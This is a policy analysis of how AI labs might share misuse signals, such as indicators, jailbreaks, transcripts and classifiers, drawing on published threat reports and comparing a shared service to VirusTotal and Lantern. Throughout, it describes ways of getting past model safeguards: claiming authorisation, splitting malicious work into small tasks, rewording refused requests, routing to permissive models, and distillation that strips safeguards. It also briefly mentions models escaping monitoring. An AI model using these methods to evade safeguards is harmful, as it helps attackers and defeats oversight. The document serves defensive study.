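| Signal | What a second lab could do with it | How easily an attacker changes it | How sure the first lab can be of harm | Damage if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators, such as domains and file hashes | Search its own logs and conversations for matches | Easily, at a small cost each time | High, if someone has seen the indicator in an attack | Low to moderate: attackers learn what to replace |
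| Account and payment identifiers | Find the same person's accounts | Easily, with fake or stolen identities | Varies: the account's owner may be a victim | High: it exposes named people, some of them innocent |
| Prompts and transcripts | Test its safeguards; look for similar conversations | At almost no cost | Low for one message, higher for a long history | Very high: private data, and sometimes dangerous answers |
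| Jailbreak patterns | Try them on its own model and fix what fails | Easily, though a general technique outlasts its wording | High that the jailbreak works, lower that its user means harm | High until the labs fix the weakness |
| Descriptions of an attacker's methods | Search for the same behaviour | More slowly, because the attacker has to reorganise the work | High, after an investigation | Moderate: attackers learn what gave them away |
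| Misuse classifiers | Get a second opinion on its own traffic | By rewording requests until they pass | Not applicable: a classifier isn't evidence about anyone | High: attackers can probe a copy in private |

Technical indicators are closest to what antivirus vendors already exchange. After Anthropic banned the operators of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, it published some of the network's domains, the address of a proxy server and the names of two app packages. Another lab could look for customers who connect through that server or mention those domains when they ask for help with code. Anthropic gave the more sensitive details, including how the apps got past app store reviews, directly to Apple and Google.

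A single indicator can expose a whole operation. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one operator because they all ran on the same web deployment, and it published the deployment's identifier. If an attacker uses a model to write malware, the lab may not need a new service, since it can upload the file to VirusTotal.

A second lab could use an email address or card number to check directly whether the same person is its customer. The email address may also link the account to crimes elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes hackers who opened a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

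But determined attackers treat accounts as disposable. Google reports that they use automated registration and professional middleware to get anonymous access to models, and keep costs down by abusing free trials. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. When Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days.

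An identifier can also lead to the wrong person. If criminals used a stolen API key and the lab shared the registered owner's details, it would be warning its competitors about the victim of the theft. One Claude account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a warning about one of them would have affected them all. Privacy law also limits what labs can share about their customers.

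Transcripts give a second lab much more to work with, because it can see what the user was trying to do and test the same requests against its own safeguards. They are also the most sensitive material a lab could share. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Xiaomi had been replaying its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. Those conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. A pool of transcripts from several labs would contain the same kinds of information. Sometimes a lab has no transcript to share because the customer used a service that doesn't retain data, as the virology platform did to hide its content.

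Jailbreaks are more promising to share, since a lab can describe a technique without identifying anyone. In one campaign, a rival company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the company used the rest in a larger attack. Malware authors use VirusTotal for similar probing. A lab that spots the successful techniques could warn other labs before the attacker tries them elsewhere.

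Many attackers don't need a clever jailbreak, though. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that researchers at the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. The attackers used tools including Claude Code and Gemini, and they usually got past the safeguards with a simple claim such as "I'm allowed to do this". Labs can't usefully add that sentence to a blocklist, because honest security testers write it too.

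A description of methods can remain useful after an attacker changes every account and domain. The fake news operator in Bangladesh used a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic expected the operator to return and built detectors for the operation's behaviour. Another lab could build a similar detector from a short written description, but the detector would stop working if the operator learned of it and changed the batch sizes.

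Labs would need a common vocabulary for these descriptions. Security companies already have a standard catalogue that gives each of attackers' methods its own identifier. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in such a catalogue, but found that the catalogue had no identifiers for the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous actors.

Sharing a classifier would be like contributing an engine to VirusTotal. If a lab gave competitors a copy and it leaked, attackers could test requests against it as often as they liked without leaving a record. A classifier also reflects its owner's rules about what to block. Anthropic's biological classifier did little to hinder two researchers' work on venoms and toxins, because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. If another lab ran that classifier and got no flag, it couldn't conclude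 that the work was harmless.

### Why a prompt isn't like a file

Anyone with a copy of the accounts clerk's fake invoice can run it again, even a year later, and test exactly the same file. Sixty engines can examine it, and a sandbox can show that it contacts a criminal's server. Vendors may disagree about whether a prank program is malware, but they can identify most malware without knowing who sent the file or why.

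If a second lab receives a suspicious prompt, it can run the prompt on its own model, but it will learn only how that model responds, not whether the sender meant harm. A request for a program that reads saved browser passwords could come from a thief or from someone building a password manager.

One person can even use the same text for two purposes. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a government minister and were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. They used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, which was also misleading but wasn't a covert political campaign. A lab that searched only for the template couldn't have told which use it had found.

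Sometimes the conversations contain no sign of the harm. The dating apps advertised real people, but Claude ran more than 4,700 of the profiles and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like ones for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed that customers thought they were paying to talk to humans. A second lab could have read thousands of these messages and found nothing to act on unless it also knew how the company advertised and charged for its apps.

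Attackers can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. An Iranian actor who was building malware and fake login pages broke the work into small web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable when the actor spread the work over smaller sessions. A chatbot user can put the answers together where the lab can't see them, whereas malware that has been split into parts has to come together on the victim's computer, where an antivirus product can examine it.

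If an attacker sends different parts of a project to different labs, the labs could connect those parts only by pooling their data. But each lab would then have to share conversations that look innocent, and almost all such conversations are innocent. OpenAI includes translating text, modifying code and creating a website in what it calls the "gray zone", where only the context shows whether a request is abusive.

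Someone whose request is refused can reword it with almost no effort, whereas a malware author who changes a program has to rebuild it and check that it still works. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic asked Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the operative gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. A hash of the first request wouldn't have matched the second, and a classifier trained on the first might have missed the second too.

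The contrast isn't absolute, since AI agents can now rebuild malware quickly, and known images of child abuse are harmful whoever has them.

### What rare misuse does to raw flags

A lab could avoid choosing between these signals by sharing everything its classifiers flag. Suppose that it handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are seriously malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

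true flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

precision = 90 / 100,090 ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, checking them all takes more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

Sharing flags gives each lab more of them but doesn't make them more accurate. If five such labs exchange all their flags, each receives about 400,000 from the other four, of which only 360 are correct. A lab that blocked every user on the list would block more than a thousand harmless users for each malicious one, assuming one conversation per user. To make even half of its flags correct, a lab would have to reduce its false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million.

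A second check makes the flags much more accurate. Suppose the lab next looks at each flagged account's wider behaviour, and this check keeps 80% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true flags and about 100 false ones, so 42% are now correct. The lab misses 18 more malicious conversations, but its investigators can read the remaining 172 in full.

Labs' investigators already narrow down flags in stages, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes. Their final findings are much better to share than the original flag, but an investigation takes time, and the attacker can continue at other labs in the meantime.

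Raw flags might still be useful if two labs had flagged the same person. Suppose 10 million people use both labs, 20 of them seriously malicious, and each lab's classifier has the same error rates for people as in the earlier example. If the classifiers' errors are independent, both labs flag about 16 of the malicious users and 10 of the innocent ones, so about 62% of these double flags are correct.

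But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because classifiers can share weaknesses just as antivirus engines do. If the second lab also flagged a tenth of the people the first had wrongly flagged, both labs would wrongly flag about 1,000 people instead of 10, and precision would fall to 1.6%.

### Attackers who use several labs' models

A pool is worth the trouble only if the same people misuse more than one lab's models. Published cases show that some do.

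In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed that someone it had already removed was active on ChatGPT again, and told Anthropic. Anthropic credits that tip with starting its investigation, in which it found and banned the account that was writing the tweets. The campaign was small and doesn't seem to have influenced any real people.

In another case, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024 that it called "A2Z". Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude the following year, and its public report was detailed enough for OpenAI to recognise the same actor. OpenAI confirmed the match to reporters, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). It is unclear whether the actor used both companies' models at the same time or moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT. A private warning would have been most useful if it moved.

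Other actors use several models, each for a different job. The dating-app company used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other labs involved, none of which could have seen the whole scheme from its own traffic.

Some attackers choose a second lab because its safeguards are weaker. The virology platform automatically sent a competitor's model the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a prohibited prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model by training on its answers. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's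 leading model. In cases like these, one lab's refusals are a useful warning for the next lab.

The evidence is weaker in several other cases. A propaganda group, probably Russian, asked ChatGPT for video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to research how DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could automate their phishing, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead. The operator in Bangladesh probably gave Claude's image prompts to another model, since Claude couldn't produce the images.

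It is much harder to say how common this is. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was "increasingly" disrupting actors who appeared to use several models. It had reported on more than 40 networks by then but didn't say how many fitted this pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says only that threat activity is "not always limited to one AI model".

At least five of the roughly 44 cases in Anthropic's September report involve another lab's models. Four are the Kenyan campaign, the dating apps, the virology platform and Zhipu. The fifth is MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that set up a reseller for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect users' conversations for training. This share, about one in nine, may be too high for misuse in general because Anthropic chose the most notable cases. But Anthropic also usually can't see what its users do elsewhere,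 which lowers the count.

Each lab's reports share that second limitation. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described itself as "only one part" of the world of AI and welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports for covering more of it. Logs from attackers' own computers could reveal more, because one machine may hold records from several companies' tools. Biasini describes such logs but doesn't say how many attackers used more than one lab's models. Labs could measure that overlap directly by comparing their lists of banned users.

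### What no lab sees

Even a pool that included every large American lab would miss people who run models themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. The developer doesn't see these users' prompts and has no account to ban.

OpenAI learned about one apparent example only because a user wanted help with editing. In October 2025 the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese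 open-weight models, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

Banning someone from a hosted model also does not disable software they have already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses models running on local computers to write its intelligence files. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with further development but did not stop the system.

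Attackers can switch models in the middle of a task. Biasini describes one who gave up on a model with safeguards and moved to an uncensored version, which did the work. A pool's records will therefore tend to over-represent people who don't know how to switch or don't bother. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same point about Anthropic's data on 832 malicious accounts, because more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being monitored.

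Many capable attackers still use hosted models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two probably Chinese operations that wrote their propaganda with ChatGPT, although China's wider strategy emphasises locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't tell why the operations chose an American model. One likely attraction is that hosted models are better. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model. A pool could still catch people who want the strongest models, as long as only its members offer them.

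Labs outside the pool leave another gap, because no one else can normally see their users' conversations. Anthropic saw some in 2026, when it discovered that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. DeepSeek's customers included engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police, with a tool that compared people's movements with police records. The engineers thought they were using DeepSeek, and Anthropic would never have seen their requests if DeepSeek had answered them itself.

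Those labs can also acquire some of the abilities that a pool is meant to police. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used Claude's written-out reasoning to help train newer versions of Qwen. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to a model trained this way.

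## The exchanges of misuse information that AI labs already run

Six large American companies already exchange some information about misuse through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about certain risks from frontier AI. This exchange is the closest thing the labs have to VirusTotal, but only the six companies have been using it, and each decides what to share. VirusTotal accepts files from anyone and automatically passes them on to vendors.

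### What the agreement covers

At first, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports. It also spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

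The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, so a lab might share details of a suspected attacker or technical indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities of a model that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

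A lab can discover a capability of concern before any user has done anything wrong, so the capability isn't a misuse signal, but it can still be a useful warning to other labs. If one lab finds in testing that its new model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, the others have a reason to check their own models before releasing them.

The companies also limited what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A lab that receives a jailbreak may test its own model against it, improve its monitoring, build profiles of attackers, or generate artificial examples and fine-tune the model to resist them. The list doesn't include making a model better at ordinary tasks or winning customers from the lab that admitted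 the weakness. VirusTotal's ban on using its results to discredit a vendor serves much the same purpose, since few companies would reveal their failures to competitors who could advertise them.

The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the information reaches the teams working on each problem and is specific enough for them to use. As a result, the agreement seems to leave out most everyday misuse. Suppose the person who sent the accounts clerk a fake invoice had written the email with a chatbot. On a plain reading, none of the three categories covers this, because the fraudster used an ordinary account, didn't attack the model, and can't cause harm on the scale of a biological weapon. The categories also don't clearly cover the person in Kenya who wrote political tweets with Claude, although OpenAI warned Anthropic about that person. The labs presumably exchange many such warnings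 directly, as antivirus researchers did before they had a central service.

The Forum has not published any minimum contribution requirement like the Cyber Threat Alliance's. A member could therefore read what the others send and contribute very little. This may not matter much among six companies, because the other five would soon notice, but it would matter more if the Forum admitted twenty.

People outside the six companies have no direct way to contribute, whereas much of VirusTotal's value comes from uploads by people who don't work for a vendor. Outsiders find many jailbreaks too, but they have to approach each lab separately. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report one. He runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs before release. Even with its contacts at labs, FAR.AI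 found that they disputed the severity of its findings and promised no particular response. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to go through this process five times, or may give up after the first.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had used the channel for all three categories. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is the nearest equivalent to a batch of malware samples, because a second lab can run every entry against its own model, keep the ones that work, and train its classifiers to recognise them.

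The members also used the arrangement to produce guidance on how a model should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing it. Dual-use prompts are requests that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both make. This work could eventually make the labs' classifiers more comparable, which would help because a flag from one lab may at present only mean that its rules are stricter.

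The Forum planned to invite non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in June its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that it had the same six members. The six don't include xAI or any Chinese lab.

The Frontier Model Forum said the first year's sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no examples with numbers. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed nothing further on the results. So outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the members have exchanged, how quickly warnings arrive, or how often recipients act on them.

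The Forum has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of jailbreaks that work on several models would be very useful to attackers. Publishing totals and average delays would reveal much less. Researchers were able to measure VirusTotal's coverage and delays because it sells its feed of reports, but outsiders can't buy the Forum's.

A few numbers would be enough to judge whether the exchange is useful. Suppose members shared 1,000 jailbreaks in a year, 300 of them worked on a second lab's model, and that lab already knew about 250 of those. The lab would have learned of 50 new jailbreaks that worked on its model, or 5% of what it received. Those 50 might still justify the effort, particularly if they were serious and arrived before an attacker tried them. But the number of jailbreaks shared would be a poor measure of success, for the same reason that the size of a malware feed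 is.

### Sharing evidence of copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about a different problem, Chinese competitors copying their models. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, but FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes the news as an announcement by the companies.

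The technique is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Labs often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The Forum calls it adversarial when an outsider does it without permission, as Anthropic says Alibaba did to Claude.

Each question in such a campaign can look ordinary. The signs of a campaign are its volume, its repeated templates, and many accounts behaving as if one person controlled them. A company caught by one lab can move its accounts to another, and a description of the pattern would help the second lab recognise the campaign.

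The labs have a security reason to stop adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The danger is greater if the student's developer releases the model openly. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation.

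But the labs also have money at stake. FDD points out that many leading Chinese models are cheap or free, so a company that copies an expensive American model can sell that model's abilities for less. This commercial interest doesn't conflict with the security argument, which would hold without it, but it explains why this kind of sharing was easier to start than most.

If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a fraudster, Anthropic does the work and OpenAI's users benefit. Anthropic gains only if OpenAI later returns the favour. Warning OpenAI about a company that is copying models helps Anthropic immediately, because a cheap copy of ChatGPT would compete with Claude too. The free-riding problem that troubled VirusTotal is therefore much weaker for warnings about copying, and the April episode is only weak evidence that labs would exchange warnings about scams or propaganda as readily.

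This exchange is better evidence that the three companies can share warnings at all. A lab can hardly detect a copying campaign without information about accounts and traffic, so the companies have presumably found a way to share that information that their lawyers accept. They may not be very comfortable with it, since Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

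### Longer-running exchanges in other fields

Technology companies have shared warnings about abusive users and material for much longer than AI labs have. The programme most like a shared misuse service is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in November 2023 to fight online child sexual abuse. An offender may approach a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and store images on a third company's servers, so each company sees only part of the crime.

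A company that finds such an offender can upload signals to Lantern, such as an email address, username, web address or image hash. Other participants check the signals against their own platforms. A match only starts an investigation, and each company decides under its own rules whether to ban anyone. The labs would need roughly the same system for fraudsters, with the same danger that one wrong signal could cause an innocent person to lose several accounts.

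In an early trial, the file-storage company MEGA shared web addresses that it had removed for containing abuse material. Meta used them to begin an investigation that led it to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. Meta then shared what it had learned with the other participants.

Lantern has also published more about its results than the Frontier Model Forum has. By the end of 2024, it had about two dozen participants and held about a million signals. The Tech Coalition reported that shared signals had helped companies act against more than 100,000 accounts that year. That figure doesn't show how many of the accounts the companies would have found anyway, but it does measure action against offenders and not just the amount of material companies uploaded.

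The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has a narrower exchange. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 and brought in a hash database they had started the year before. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and other members can then look for the same video on their own services. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these are perceptual, meaning that similar images have similar hashes, so a slightly cropped copy still matches. By 2022 the database held roughly two million hashes from members, but that number gives little indication of how much terrorist material they had removed.

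Labs could use such a database to check images and videos that users upload, as Anthropic already does for child abuse images. It wouldn't help with written requests, which users can easily reword. This is probably the main reason the labs can't simply copy GIFCT, even though three of the Frontier Model Forum's members, counting YouTube's owner Google, helped create it. Google and Meta were also among Lantern's first participants. However, all these companies also run large services for storing or publishing material, so their membership doesn't show that they share signals from their chatbots.

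MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, started an exchange for AI in October 2024. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative collects reports of attacks on AI systems and other failures, removes identifying details, and gives the results to trusted contributors. Microsoft helped to develop it, together with security companies and large users of AI such as banks. Some incidents also appear as case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The scheme mainly helps organisations protect the AI they use. For example, a bank may learn how someone tricked another bank's chatbot. The scheme won't help a lab identify criminals among its customers.

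The US government has also proposed an exchange, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Companies in many industries, including banking and electricity, already use such centres to warn each other about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly responsible for the AI-ISAC.

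Progress on the centre has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. FDD reported no timeline in April either, and the centre doesn't appear to have opened since.

Some of the people a new centre is meant to serve doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. Both run organisations or channels that a new centre might compete with, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their advice may still be right. CISA already had a voluntary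 process for companies to share information about AI security incidents and weaknesses, set out in a playbook six months before the Action Plan appeared (CISA, 2025).

| Exchange | Participants | What they exchange | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | General statements, no figures |
| Lantern | About two dozen technology companies at the end of 2024 | Account details, web addresses and hashes linked to child sexual abuse | Action against over 100,000 accounts in 2024 |
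| GIFCT database | Online platforms | Hashes of terrorist material | About two million hashes by 2022 |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Trusted contributors, including Microsoft | Anonymised incidents involving AI systems | Some public case studies |
| AI-ISAC | None yet | Threats to AI security | None |

Of these exchanges, only Lantern routinely shares identifiers of people who misuse a service, as a shared misuse service would. It covers only a crime that no company wants to be seen tolerating, and American law already requires companies to report material they find that involves that crime. The labs agree much less about what counts as unacceptable political persuasion or security research.

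### Reporting to governments

Labs also have legal duties to report some incidents to governments, which people often confuse with sharing between labs. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers.

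These duties cover very little of what a misuse team sees in a normal week. In California, critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may also count, but a romance scammer with a hundred victims doesn't.

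Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak that gets its model to give useful advice on making a pathogen, but no sign that anyone has used it. The lab may well not have to report it, since it has caused no harm, but the other labs would want to know immediately. If someone later uses the jailbreak and causes mass casualties, the lab has to tell the state, which doesn't have to tell the other labs. A good reporting system could therefore leave the other labs no better protected.

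The Forum goes further in its May 2026 brief, arguing that sharing must not trigger a duty to report. It says companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling a competitor about a near miss also meant having to tell a regulator. This is plausible, and the problem could also affect the company that receives a warning. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a warning from another lab could conceivably start that period for a lab that had noticed nothing.

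The argument comes from an industry body, though, and its members would generally prefer fewer duties. Exempting shared information from reporting would also be risky, because a lab could tell the Forum about a serious incident to avoid telling the state. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by making the duty to report depend only on what happened, so that sharing information neither creates nor removes the duty.

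Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for reporting safety incidents and for testing models before release. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes it as modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hope to start it by early 2027 without government oversight, and its enforcement powers are unclear.

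### When a shared finding reaches the government

An episode in June 2026 gave labs a more immediate reason to be careful. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model within three days of its release. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, but Amazon's chief executive is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials.

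On 12 June the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and a related model, Mythos, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

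Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but other labs could check this kind of claim. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

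Both companies belong to the Forum, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention the Forum's channel, so the episode isn't a test of the agreement. It also didn't involve a legal duty to report, so the protection the Forum wants for shared information wouldn't have prevented it. A lab that learns of a jailbreak of a competitor's model now has to consider that a warning could take the competitor's best model off the market, and the competitor has to consider the same risk before asking for help. But a government that believes a model is dangerous can't be expected to ignore the evidence because it came from another company. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government itself when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

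Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the labs had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic then published a draft scale from 0 to 4, on which each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor asks how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If it gives the attacker nothing new, the score is zero regardless of the other answers.

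The Frontier Model Forum had released a similar framework by 10 November 2026, when Ferreira (2026) covered it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four categories that closely match Anthropic's questions. The framework applies only to cyberattacks, and the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December.

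In an exchange of jailbreaks, a common rating scale would help a recipient decide which of several hundred entries to fix first, but the recipient can't simply adopt the sender's rating. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. That would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner can find the flaw. The rating can differ just as much between two models on the same day, since a jailbreak that unlocks expert help from one may get only textbook advice from another. Each lab would therefore have to run the jailbreak on its own model and rate the result. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

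## How a shared misuse service could work, and how it could be attacked

The Frontier Model Forum lets six labs send each other warnings. A shared misuse service would also process each warning, for example by checking it against other labs' records or running it through their classifiers. Labs could build one in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much each lab has to reveal.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what would most improve AI security. Information sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems. But most published proposals for sharing information describe an institution and give little detail on how it would process a warning. Those details have to come from other fields, and the pooled scanner described here is extrapolated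 entirely from VirusTotal.

### Four designs

| Design | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator exchange | Domains, file hashes, account details | Members search their own records for each entry | Leads for each member's investigators |
| Private matching | Lists of banned accounts, in masked form | Software compares the lists without unmasking them | The accounts on both lists, or just their number |
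| Pooled scanner | A short excerpt from a conversation, without names | Several labs' misuse classifiers examine it | A verdict from each lab |
| Clearing house | A case file from a lab's investigation | Analysts check the evidence and connect it with other cases | A verified summary |

Suppose a lab bans the fraudster who used its chatbot to write fake invoices. With an indicator exchange, the lab would upload the fraudster's email address and the domain that hosted the malware, along with the type of misuse and how the lab learned of it. Other labs would then search their own records for the address and the domain. Lantern, an exchange that technology companies use to fight child sexual abuse, already works much like this. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, and 31 companies had joined by the end of that year. In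 one case, signals from Meta led the payments company Block to 18 accounts that seemed to be buying or selling abuse material.

Labs wouldn't need much new software to run a shared misuse service. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a simple shared database of the traces that AI agents leave, such as patterns in the domain names they generate, and suggests hosting it on MISP, an existing threat intelligence platform. The proposal is meant for detecting AI agents that have escaped control, but the same kind of database could hold indicators of human misuse. Gekker and colleagues also recommend extending established formats such as STIX instead of inventing new ones.

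A pooled scanner would copy VirusTotal most closely. Suppose a lab's reviewers can't decide whether a request for a program that reads saved browser passwords is innocent. They cut the conversation down to a few messages, remove the names and submit the excerpt. Four other labs run it through their own classifiers and each return a verdict with a category such as "credential theft". The classifiers run on each lab's own computers, so no lab has to hand one over.

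The verdicts would show whether other labs treat such requests as misuse, but not what the user intended. The other labs could also search their own users' conversations for similar ones, which might well be more useful than the verdicts.

The labs would have to be selective about what they submit. In the earlier example, if five labs shared every raw flag, each would receive about 400,000 from the others, almost all of them wrong. If each lab submitted only the 172 flags left after a check of the accounts' wider behaviour, each would scan 688.

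A clearing house would rely more on people. Its analysts would receive a case from one lab, check the evidence, look for links to earlier cases and send the other labs a summary of what to search for. They could have pieced together the dating-app scheme, for example.

Most published proposals are closest to this design. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) argues for central reporting because banned users can move to another model. The suggested precedent is American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find to a national clearing house but not to look for it. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that such a duty can give companies a reason to look less.

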